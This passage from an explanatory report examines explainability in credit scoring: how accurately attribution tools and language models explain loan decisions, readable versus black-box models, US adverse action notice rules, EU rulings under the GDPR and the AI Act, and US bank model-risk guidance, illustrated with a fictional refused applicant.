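The consistency results are more reassuring. High-fidelity tools mostly agreed with one another, while low-fidelity ones were more likely to contradict the rest. Many of the remaining disagreements between high-fidelity tools were about detail. For example, a complex model may have separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late, and one tool might pick the 60-day input while another picks the 90-day input. When the researchers grouped such inputs into broader families, most of the disagreements disappeared.

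Grouping makes sense for an applicant, who would read "late mortgage payments" in either case. But it wouldn't settle the disagreement over the applicant with low income and high utilisation, because those problems belong in separate families. A lender would also still have to decide how broad the families should be, since one as broad as "credit history" would produce almost perfect agreement but give the applicant almost no information.

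The credit bureau had required the researchers to hide the descriptions of some inputs, so they could not turn their results into the reasons lenders put in an adverse action notice, the letter a US lender must send after a refusal. They therefore tested the information that would go into writing a notice, not the notice itself. Their models had also gone through much less testing and revision than a real lender's would.

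### Finding a disparity and removing it

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports that US lenders have run programmes to detect and reduce algorithmic discrimination for decades, but that little is known about how these work in practice. One long-standing approach is to find the inputs that contribute most to a gap between groups, then drop or change them. Blattner and Spiess tested both steps.

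The first half worked with some tools. When the researchers gave each group the same distribution of the inputs these tools had identified, the disparities shrank considerably. Other tools did no better than selecting inputs at random, as was also the case with refusals.

The second half mostly failed, even when the diagnosis was correct. Some companies recommended dropping a few of the inputs that contributed most to the disparities, but doing so did not make the models significantly fairer and made their predictions significantly worse. Suppose the invented lender removes card utilisation because it lowers scores more in one group than in another. The retrained model can recover some of the same information from, say, the number of cards with a balance. Much of the gap then remains, while the model loses the information that only utilisation provided.

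Automated searches did better. One kind trains the model both to predict well and to keep the gap between groups small. Another, adversarial debiasing, adds a second model that predicts each person's group from the first model's output, and penalises the first model when that prediction is correct. Both produced a range of models with different balances of accuracy and fairness, from which the lender could choose.

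This result supports Krishnan's point that people who want non-discrimination should work on it directly. A compliance officer can use an attribution to find where a disparity comes from, which may help her decide whether it is justified, but the attribution is a poor guide to removing the disparity.

### A scorecard for explainability

Ye and Chen (2025), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, propose that lenders score a credit model's explainability on five dimensions:

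- **Inherent interpretability:** whether an ordinary analyst can understand the model's structure without extra tools
- **Global explanations:** whether the lender can describe the model's overall logic, for example in documents for a regulator
- **Local explanations:** whether it can explain individual decisions such as refusals
- **Consistency:** whether similar cases get the same explanation
- **Complexity:** whether the lender can communicate the model and its results to people without technical training

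A lender can weight the dimensions to suit the purpose. For credit applications, Ye and Chen suggest giving local explanations more weight.

However, the scheme leaves out fidelity. A tool that told every refused applicant "your card debt is too high" could score well on the last three dimensions, because it explains each decision, treats similar cases alike and is easy to understand, yet it could be wrong about half the applicants. The FinRegLab results show that this danger is real, since some commercial tools did no better than chance.

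Ye and Chen tested their approach on about 113,000 loans from Prosper, an online marketplace where individuals lend to each other. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network, and applied LIME and SHAP. They conclude that these methods can make complex models as explainable as simple ones. But they acknowledge that they did not rigorously compare the methods' fidelity, stability or computational demands, so this conclusion goes further than their evidence. Their approach is more useful as a list of questions for a lender to ask, with fidelity added at the top.

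### Language models as explainers

Some finance staff already use language models to turn attributions into ordinary sentences. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can repeat an attribution accurately and whether they can produce one themselves. The researchers trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 loans from the online lender LendingClub, using 24 inputs per loan. They then ranked the inputs for 500 borrowers by their contribution to each prediction, using SHAP for XGBoost and the weights for the logistic regression.

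In the first test, three language models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer models) received the correct ranking and had to return it as a list. They made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, when Claude wrote "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in the name of an input that counts missed payments. This mistake could lead a borrower to dispute something the lender never claimed.

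In the second test, the language models received the borrower's details, the predicted risk and the real outcome, but not the ranking. They had to name the four most important inputs. In some runs they also received two worked examples. The table shows the average share of the four correct inputs that they named.

| | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
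|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Picking four of the 24 inputs at random would give 16.7% on average, so several of these results are no better than guessing, and some are worse. Even in the best result, about two of the four reasons were wrong.

The scores below chance suggest that the language models used a different definition of importance. For the logistic regression, Geng and colleagues multiplied each weight by the borrower's value for that input. Unless the values are first centred on their averages, this compares the borrower with someone whose inputs are all zero. Without centring, our applicant's income would contribute +80 points in the invented formula and her clean history +100, although both count against her when she is compared with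 the average applicant. A language model that drew on general knowledge of credit would probably compare her with the average applicant.

The test's design also made it nearly impossible to pass. Nobody, however much they know about lending, can work out how a particular model weighs 24 inputs by looking at one borrower's file and one prediction. A stronger language model would lack the same information. If it could run the credit model with altered inputs, it could calculate an attribution properly, but the explanation would then come from that calculation.

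Geng and colleagues conclude that lenders should use language models to put supplied attributions into words, not to generate them. The evidence against generating attributions is good. The evidence for putting them into words is thinner, because the models only had to copy a ranked list, which is much easier than writing a letter. A letter has to say whether each input helped or harmed the applicant, and it may imply that changing one input would reverse the decision. A model that copied every list perfectly could still mislead an applicant with two problems by writing "your low income was the main reason", since a higher income alone might not reverse the decision.

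### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that lenders should use models that don't need post-hoc explanations, however good the explanation tools become. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, the lender could use it in place of the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong. People can also manipulate models and post-hoc explanations so that the explanations mislead.

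Rudin also argues that lenders need not give up accuracy to get a readable model. When the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, as credit records do, she expects a carefully built readable model to predict about as well as a black box. Many models usually fit such data almost equally well, and she thinks it likely that at least one is readable. She argues that a lender should not use a black box for an important decision when an equally accurate readable model exists.

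Results on credit data partly support her. The first two rows of the table use the same home-equity data and show the percentage of cases that each model classified correctly. The third row shows the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the percentage of defaulters flagged as risky minus the percentage of repayers flagged, at the cut-off that best separates the two groups.

| Study | Readable models | Black box |
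|---|---|---|
| IBM demonstration | Two rules: 69.7%; 36 weighted terms: 72.6% | Neural network: 72.2% |
| Davis and colleagues | Short rules: 70% to 72% | Neural network: 74.75% |
| Geng and colleagues | Logistic regression: about 29 | XGBoost: about 40 |

In the IBM demonstration, the 36-term model did as well as the neural network. Davis and colleagues found that the black box did better, but their neural network also beat IBM's by two and a half points on the same data. How developers prepare the data and train a model may therefore affect its performance as much as whether people can read it.

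The LendingClub gap is much larger. But the readable model in that comparison was a plain weighted sum, while IBM's included thresholds, such as a penalty for accounts with an average age of 52 months or less. A readable model with thresholds might have closed part of the gap, but Geng and colleagues did not try one. Ye and Chen also found that a neural network did best, again with logistic regression as the only readable alternative. A lender can't learn from either study how much accuracy it would lose by using the best readable model it could build.

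The best reply to Rudin is that much of this is right but doesn't apply everywhere. When a black box does predict better, a lender that gives it up will refuse more people who would have repaid and lend to more who can't. Those people are harmed too, even if the model that misjudged them was easy to read. Her argument about faithfulness is also strongest against explanations that use a simple model to stand in for the whole black box. A counterfactual is a much narrower claim, which the lender can check by running the model again with the changed details. If the black box approves our applicant when utilisation is changed to 53%, the counterfactual is true, however complicated the model is.

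Readability also has limits, as Lipton pointed out. Arya and colleagues admit that a model with tens of rules takes effort to interpret, and they added charts to make it easier. A data scientist could work through the 36-term model in an afternoon, but an applicant reading a letter probably could not. She would still need someone to select the parts that matter to her, and that person might select poorly.

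Rudin's position therefore makes most sense as a burden of proof on the black box. A lender should build the best readable model it can, measure how much a black box would improve on it for the lender's own customers, and use the black box only if the improvement justifies the extra work of explaining it. The rule that refuses anyone with a low income or high utilisation shows the benefit of a readable model. Attribution methods give conflicting explanations of even this simple rule, but a loan officer who can read it can see without them that the applicant has both problems, and can tell her so.

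## What the law entitles a loan applicant to be told

A loan officer who can read the lender's rule can tell a refused applicant what went wrong. In the United States and the European Union, the law requires lenders to tell the applicant something even if nobody on their staff can read the model. These legal duties are better evidence of what a society has decided applicants need than of what helps them, because a legislature can require a letter without testing whether anyone understands it.

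### Three questions for an explanation

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) examines when the law makes people explain their decisions and whether AI systems could meet the same standard. According to the paper, an explanation should answer at least one of three questions. We can answer all three from the invented formula, under which our applicant scored 560 and needed 600.

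- **What were the main factors in the decision?** Card utilisation cost her the most points, followed by her income and her clean credit history.
- **Would changing a particular factor have changed the decision?** With the average utilisation of 40% she would have scored 620 and got the loan. With the average income she would have scored 580, which is still a refusal.
- **Why did two similar people get different results?** A neighbour with the same income and history but utilisation of 50% would score 605, and the lender would approve the loan.

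The lender could give these answers without publishing its code, which is why Doshi-Velez and her co-authors kept explanation separate from transparency. They wanted an explanation to cover the particular case and to remain accurate when the inputs change. If a lender names card utilisation as decisive, its model should approve the same applicant once her utilisation is low enough.

They also say that people usually demand an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the person who made it, knowing about a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. Under US lending law, however, a consumer who is refused credit is entitled to reasons even if nobody suspects a mistake.

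### The reasons a US lender has to give

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. In 1976, Congress added a duty to give reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with an official commentary. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice with either the reasons or a statement that she can ask for them within 60 days.

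The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or qualifying score. "You scored 560 and needed 600" would be insufficient, even if accurate, because the applicant couldn't tell from it what had lowered her score.

The reasons must also describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal factor. This applies even if the applicant would not see what a factor, such as the age of a car in the commentary's example, has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

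When a person and a model both play a part, the reasons must come from whichever of them led to the refusal. Suppose our applicant had scored 610, and the loan officer had then refused her because of something in her file. The lender would have to give the officer's reason, even if card utilisation had also lowered her score. If her score had been neither high enough for approval nor low enough for refusal, and the officer had then refused her, the notice would need reasons from both the model and the officer.

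The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

### Writing our applicant's notice

Regulation B doesn't prescribe one method for choosing the principal reasons from a scoring system, but the commentary describes two acceptable ones. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. For example, if people who just pass earn $45,000, use 60% of their card limit and have five clean years of credit history on average, a lender using the second method would compare the applicant with those figures.

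| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Her shortfall | Average, people who just passed | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80 | 100 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| Card utilisation | −120 | −60 | 60 | −90 | 30 |
| Clean history | 100 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Score, including the starting 500 | 560 | 660 | 100 | 600 | 40 |

Card utilisation ranks first in both comparisons. Clean history ties with income for second in the comparison with all applicants, but is not a reason in the comparison with people who just passed. The lender could therefore lawfully send her either two reasons or three. The comparison with people who just passed seems more useful to her, because its shortfalls add up to the 40 points she lacked.

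Both methods require each factor to have its own points. A black-box model doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender first has to calculate them with an attribution method. Different attribution methods can give different main reasons when inputs interact.

If the lender compares her with people who just passed, her notice might look like this:

> **Statement of credit denial**
>
> **Credit requested:** Loan
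>
> **Action taken:** We have refused your application.
>
> **Principal reasons for our decision:**
> Percentage of credit-card limit in use
> Income
>
> **Outside information:** We used a report from a credit bureau. (The bureau's name and address follow.)
>
> **Your rights:** Federal law prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants. (The standard wording follows, with the name and address of the federal agency that oversees this lender.)
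>
> (Name and address of the lender)

This notice answers the question about main factors but not the other two. It doesn't say that utilisation of 53% would have been low enough, or even that 80% is too high, so someone who thinks lenders like to see a card in regular use might conclude that 80% was too low. Lenders are free to add these details, and it would be considerate to do so.

The notice also leaves out the figures the lender used. If the credit bureau had reported utilisation of 80% when the true figure was 50%, the applicant would learn which factor to check but not that the number was wrong. The section on outside information helps because she can ask the bureau for her report. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires that section and also requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it. These disclosures can't replace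 the lender's own reasons for the refusal, and they depend on where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower refused after a review of her rent payments has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record.

### Complex models and two withdrawn circulars

Regulation B applies to simple and complex models alike, but lenders may be unable to say which factors led to a refusal when they use a black-box model. The CFPB addressed this in Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a policy statement for the authorities that enforce lending law. It concluded that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this means it can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence.

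The CFPB noted in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender that relied on them had to be able to check their accuracy. It warned that this might be impossible with less interpretable models. The warning mattered because some commercial tools did no better in FinRegLab's tests than picking inputs at random.

Circular 2023-03 was about the sample forms in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB (2024) explained that if the real reason was not on the list, a lender could not tick the closest one but had to change the form or write the real reason under "other". If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believed her profession affected her future income. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped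 would probably have to name the type of shop or its location, because "purchasing history" would be too vague.

The same reasoning would apply to the 30-point postcode penalty in our earlier example. If one applicant in ten lives in the penalised district, the average penalty across all applicants is 3 points, so our applicant's shortfall on postcode is 27. That puts postcode second, behind card utilisation at 60 and ahead of income and clean history at 20 each. A notice that gave only utilisation and income would leave out a principal reason. Naming the postcode would tell the applicant about the penalty, though the penalty might still be unlawful discrimination.

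On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with many other guidance documents. Its acting director explained in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the agency would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The agency was also cutting back its enforcement, and would not prioritise action against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance. The withdrawal was "not necessarily final", pending a review.

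The notice says that the guidance was in many instances inconsistent with the law, but it doesn't say this about either circular specifically. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) is therefore slightly generous to the guidance when it says that the notice does not challenge the content of any of the 67 documents.

Lenders must still give reasons after the withdrawal. The circulars imposed no legal requirements and drew most of their reasoning from the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary. The CFPB's current commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, still requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored and to include every principal reason. The changes to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 concern discrimination and special lending programmes, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. None of these rules makes an exception for models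 that are hard to understand.

The withdrawal removed the worked examples about professions and shopping and the explicit warning about post-hoc methods, but the CFPB may since have restored the central point. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. According to Liput, lenders that use complex algorithms remain fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons, even if their model is "uninterpretable". Liput does not mention the examples or the warning.

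Unless the CFPB has restored those examples too, a lender could argue more easily than before that "insufficient income" is specific enough for a refusal based on someone's profession, though the stated reason must still describe the factor the lender actually scored. Applicants may also find it harder to get the CFPB to act, but state attorneys general and other federal regulators can enforce consumer lending law.

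### A €10 phone contract in Austria

The leading European case arose from a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing insufficient in an automated assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide this information, or at least to explain adequately why it couldn't.

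The customer then had to get the ruling enforced, and the court in Vienna that dealt with enforcement wasn't sure what the company had to hand over. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law, lists what the Vienna court had in mind:

- the data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company gave the customer on each factor
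- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- the scores that other people received under the same rule in the six months before and after hers

The intervals matter if a lender scores people in bands. Suppose our lender gave the same points to everyone with utilisation from 70% to 80%. Our applicant could cut hers from 80% to 72% and gain no points, which she could not have foreseen without knowing the bands. The other people's scores would help with the third question from Doshi-Velez and her co-authors, since the applicant could look for people like herself who had scored higher.

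The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret the GDPR, and the CJEU answered in Case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how.

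A company would not meet this duty merely by handing over the algorithm, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. Our three-input formula might be an exception, but most applicants would still need help with the arithmetic. The CJEU suggested that a company could give counterfactual information by telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. It presented this as one suitable approach, not a requirement.

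Under this ruling, a European version of our lender might write: "We used your income of $40,000, your card utilisation of 80% and your five years without a missed payment. High utilisation lowers the score, while higher income and more clean years raise it. We would have approved your application if your utilisation had been about 53%, with everything else the same." This is longer than the American notice, which lists two reasons, but the applicant could use it to check the figures and plan for next year.

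Some earlier European rulings had required much less. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes an Amsterdam appeal court decision that required a company to disclose only the overall weights of the factors, and mentions a similar approach in Austria. Our lender could have met that standard with a purely global explanation, by sending every refused applicant the same list of three weights.

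The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case in December 2023, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if the firm that receives the score draws strongly on it. The ruling largely prevents a scoring company from arguing that the right doesn't apply to it because the phone operator or bank made the decision.

### Trade secrets

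Scoring companies have a commercial interest in keeping their formulas private. The CJEU ruled that a company can't withhold information just by declaring it a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores the Vienna court wanted to include.

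Tomsett and colleagues expected a system's owners to decide how much each role could see, but here an outsider decides.

Counterfactual information doesn't entirely remove the conflict. Suppose our lender tells the applicant that utilisation of about 53%, an income of $60,000 or seven clean years would each have been enough. She can then work out that two more clean years count as much as an extra $20,000 of income. With a few such letters, someone could work out the relative weights of a simple formula. A complex model would be harder to reconstruct, but a company with one might still want to limit how many alternatives it offers. An authority would then have to decide whether one counterfactual is enough for the applicant to understand and challenge the decision.

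### Article 86 and the consumer credit rules

A newer right, in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, including credit scoring systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

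This goes further than the GDPR right in one respect, since it also applies to decisions that are not fully automated. The wording covers the decision as well as the score, so the explanation should arguably include the pass mark of 600, which an attribution leaves out.

Article 86 may do little for borrowers, though, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski argues that the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive does provide it. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The decision need not be based solely on that processing, so an applicant could use this right even if a loan officer had reviewed her file. CDBF suggests that the Dun & Bradstreet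 ruling could guide the interpretation of Article 86, and the ruling is also relevant to the directive, which has similar wording.

The directive required member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026, whereas the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 for Article 86 and most duties concerning high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Anyone who wants to rely on Article 86 against a lender therefore needs to check which timetable is in force and whether the directive already covers the case.

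### Four uses of an explanation

Legislators and judges meant explanations to serve several purposes, and an explanation that serves one may not serve the others. The table compares what US law requires with the GDPR right as the CJEU interpreted it.

| Purpose | US adverse action notice | Explanation under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the decision | Names the main factors, but need not state how or why they counted | Covers which personal data the company used and how |
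| Correcting errors | Shows which factors to check, but need not include the recorded figures | Helps the person compare the company's data with the facts |
| Improving one's chances | Identifies what to work on, but need not state by how much | May include how different data would have changed the result |
| Contesting the decision | Names the federal agency that oversees the lender | Must enable the person to challenge the decision |

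The American notice resembles a feature attribution without the numbers, while the CJEU recommended something closer to a counterfactual. Both are local explanations, so legislators and judges in the US and Europe agree with most researchers that an applicant needs an explanation of her own case. US law reaches more people because lenders must send refused consumers a notice without being asked. A European applicant has to know about her right and use it, and the Austrian customer had to go to court more than once.

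The notices required by US law are also meant to discourage discrimination. In the 2022 circular, the CFPB cited court decisions saying that lenders are less likely to discriminate if they know they must explain themselves. The requirement could have this effect even if applicants never read the notices. A researcher who tested only how well applicants understood the notices would miss this benefit, and would have to compare lenders' decisions to measure it.

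The FCA's credit card experiment showed that applicants can need different information to contest a decision than to qualify for credit. The explanation the GDPR requires has to support a challenge, but the counterfactual the CJEU suggested mainly helps an applicant qualify next time. If our applicant learns only that she needed utilisation of 53%, she has no argument that the lender should have approved her at 80%.

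### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that consumers need a justification for a decision more than a technical explanation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrives at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge's mood may influence a ruling, but the parties are entitled to the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard.

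In his view, an attribution such as "your age contributed 40% towards the rejection" fails this test because the consumer can't tell from it whether the decision was right or what to do next. He calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction" that lets companies comply on paper without helping anyone.

For our applicant, a justification might read: "We may lend only to people who are likely to be able to repay. In our records, customers who use most of their card limit miss payments more often, and your income is not high enough to offset this risk. You can ask us to review the decision if your circumstances have changed." She would then know why the lender counts card utilisation against people, which she could not learn from the −60 in her attribution or from the American notice. She could also dispute the justification, for example by pointing out that she had just paid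 for an emergency and had never missed a payment.

Górski gives better evidence for the problem than for his solution. He cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers struggled to understand the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. Lawyers are not loan applicants, but they are used to weighing reasons, so their difficulties suggest that applicants would probably struggle too. However, he reports no experiment in which consumers given justifications understood or contested decisions better than those given well-written explanations.

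A strong reply to his argument is that a good justification may have nothing to do with the real reason. Without the postcode penalty, a neighbour of our applicant with the same income and clean history but utilisation of 50% would score 605 and get the loan. The penalty brings her down to 575. The lender could write her a persuasive letter about her below-average income and above-average card use. Its facts would be true and its argument reasonable, but she would have no way of knowing that the lender would have approved her if she lived a few streets away.

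Existing law deals with this problem better than a pure justification standard would. The neighbour scores below the average for all applicants by 27 points on postcode, 20 each on income and clean history, and 15 on utilisation, so Regulation B would require her notice to include postcode as a principal reason. The CJEU's requirement to describe the principles "actually applied" would also rule out a letter that omitted the penalty.

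Górski accepts that a lender can use technical explanations to find out how its system works, as long as a person then turns the results into something the consumer can act on. He also suggests that language models could write the justifications, but warns that they may invent facts. A language model that writes convincing reasons for any decision would make the neighbour's problem worse unless someone checked each letter against what the scoring model had done.

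The two standards therefore work best together. The lender first has to establish which factors decided the case, then defend its use of them. A lender that had to defend a penalty for living in a particular district might well remove it. The applicant can judge whether the defence is convincing, but she can't verify that the lender has named the right factors, because that requires access to the model and other people's records.

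## What bank supervisors ask of a lender's model

A bank supervisor can ask for the model and the customer records that a refused applicant never sees. Its examiners, the staff who inspect banks, want to know whether the model is sound and how it behaves across thousands of cases, including future ones. They have little use for an explanation of the applicant's score of 560.

The lender produces most of this evidence itself. Its validators check models that other people have built, and examiners then judge whether the checks were good enough. An explanation of the model may therefore help a validator long before a supervisor sees it.

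### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

For fifteen years, large US banks organised this work around SR 11-7, a 2011 guidance letter on "model risk", the danger of losing money through decisions based on a model. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

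The agencies advise banks to match their checks to the risk. A model is riskier if it is complex, rests on many assumptions or uses poor data, and it deserves closer attention if a lot of business depends on it. The invented three-input formula would need little checking if the lender used it to choose who receives a leaflet, but far more if the lender used it to decide every personal loan.

Validation has three parts. The first, conceptual soundness, covers the model's design, assumptions and data. A validator might ask why the formula includes only card debt when customers can move that debt to a personal loan, or whether the training records include a recession. She can also compare each weight with what economists know about borrowers. This is much harder with a random forest, because it has thousands of branches and none of them is based on theory.

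The agencies mention interpretability only here. They write that a bank may need to examine the theory behind some models, but that for others it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures" or a comparison with different models. A bank can therefore compare its black box with, for instance, a simpler model and never try to explain the black box. The agencies don't define "interpretability measures". A bank might use SHAP, a set of charts or a count of the model's inputs, and the sentence includes no instruction to check that the tool is accurate, although some commercial tools did no better than chance in FinRegLab's tests.

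Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose the lender made 10,000 loans last year.

| Borrowers | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 5,000 | 150 | 100 |
| Self-employed | 5,000 | 250 | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 400 |

The total is right only because two errors cancel. If 8,000 of next year's borrowers were self-employed and each group's default rate stayed the same, the model would predict 460 defaults but the lender would have 520. A validator would catch the errors only by splitting the results by type of employment.

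The third part is monitoring, which continues after launch because customers and markets change. If a recession pushed average card utilisation from 40% to 60%, the average applicant's score would drop from 660 to 630. Someone would then have to check whether people who score 600 still repay as often as before.

The agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get a model changed. The older guidance discussed validators' pay and reporting lines in detail. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the new text puts less weight on independence and judges validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' position in the organisation.

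This has some merit, since a separate department can still do poor work. In the 2020 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, data scientists leaned towards deploying a model they had found suspicious, even though they hadn't built it. But a validator who reports to the developer has an extra reason to let a fault pass.

### Small banks, chatbots and other gaps

SR 26-2 is chiefly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion under the old guidance. A smaller bank may still find it relevant if it relies heavily on complex models. The guidance isn't enforceable in itself, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

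The definition of a model is also narrower. It covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories, and excludes simple arithmetic. Our lender could argue that three multiplications aren't complex, although the weights came from statistical training. Excluding simple formulas saves effort, and anyone can read them, but somebody still has to check them because they can contain a 30-point postcode penalty as easily as complicated ones can.

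The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that act with some independence). It covers a random forest that scores loan applications, but not a language model that decides them, such as LEXMA. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, announced that the regulators would request information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December.

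PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that questions about AI had become part of routine bank examinations. On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the Trump administration's term for AI. It is meant mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out, and credit decisions are among the uses it names.

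Under the framework, examiners should focus more on what a system can do than on how sophisticated it is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes explainability as one of many factors in rating a system's risk, along with whether a decision can be reversed and how it affects customers. The law firm adds that the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

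### When the lender buys its model

A bank that buys its model from a software company may never see the code or the training data. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still understand the model's design, data and performance, and check its results, even though it may have little power to make the seller cooperate.

The EU's AI Act puts more of the responsibility on the seller. Article 13 applies to high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. It requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the firm that deploys it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps the firm explain its output. The Act's disputed timetable affects these duties as well as applicants' rights.

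Article 13 defines interpretability much as Tomsett and colleagues do, by what a particular recipient can do with the information. A provider could test whether it meets this standard by giving loan officers a set of scores, some based on out-of-date salaries, and counting how many they question. The Act does not require this test, and a provider may prefer to send a long manual. A bank that builds its own system is both provider and deployer, so one department must explain the system to another.

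### A trade-off proposed for regulators

Banks sometimes face rules that assume somebody can explain the model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) considers what regulators should do when nobody can. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, published the paper, but the views in it are the authors' own and not official BIS policy. The paper defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, without specifying which human.

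According to CDBF's Swiss commentary on the paper, strict explainability rules would in effect ban the most advanced models, including some that might manage risk better than the permitted ones. The proposed answer is to require more explanation where more is at stake, so that an internal chatbot faces a lower standard than a system that makes decisions about customers.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let a bank use a model that is hard to explain if it performs better and the bank has adequate safeguards. They are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the money a bank must have available to absorb losses. Regulators might allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or impose an output floor, which sets a minimum as a percentage of the capital required by a standard formula. Suppose the formula requires $10 million for a group of loans and the bank's model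 calculates $5 million. With a 70% floor, the bank would need at least $7 million, regardless of how the model reached its result.

A floor of this kind limits the damage from a bad model without requiring anyone to understand the model. It doesn't protect applicants, because a bank can hold enough capital while its model rejects people it should approve. The paper and SR 26-2 both match scrutiny to risk, but the paper treats a lack of explainability as a drawback that a bank has to justify. Under SR 26-2, a bank could validate a model without measuring its interpretability.

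### Unequal effects without intent

The demand for explanations also depends on what the law counts as discrimination. Until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test", also known as disparate impact. Under this test, a lender's neutral-looking practice could break the law if it harmed one group much more than others, even if nobody intended that. The practice was allowed if it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less unequal way.

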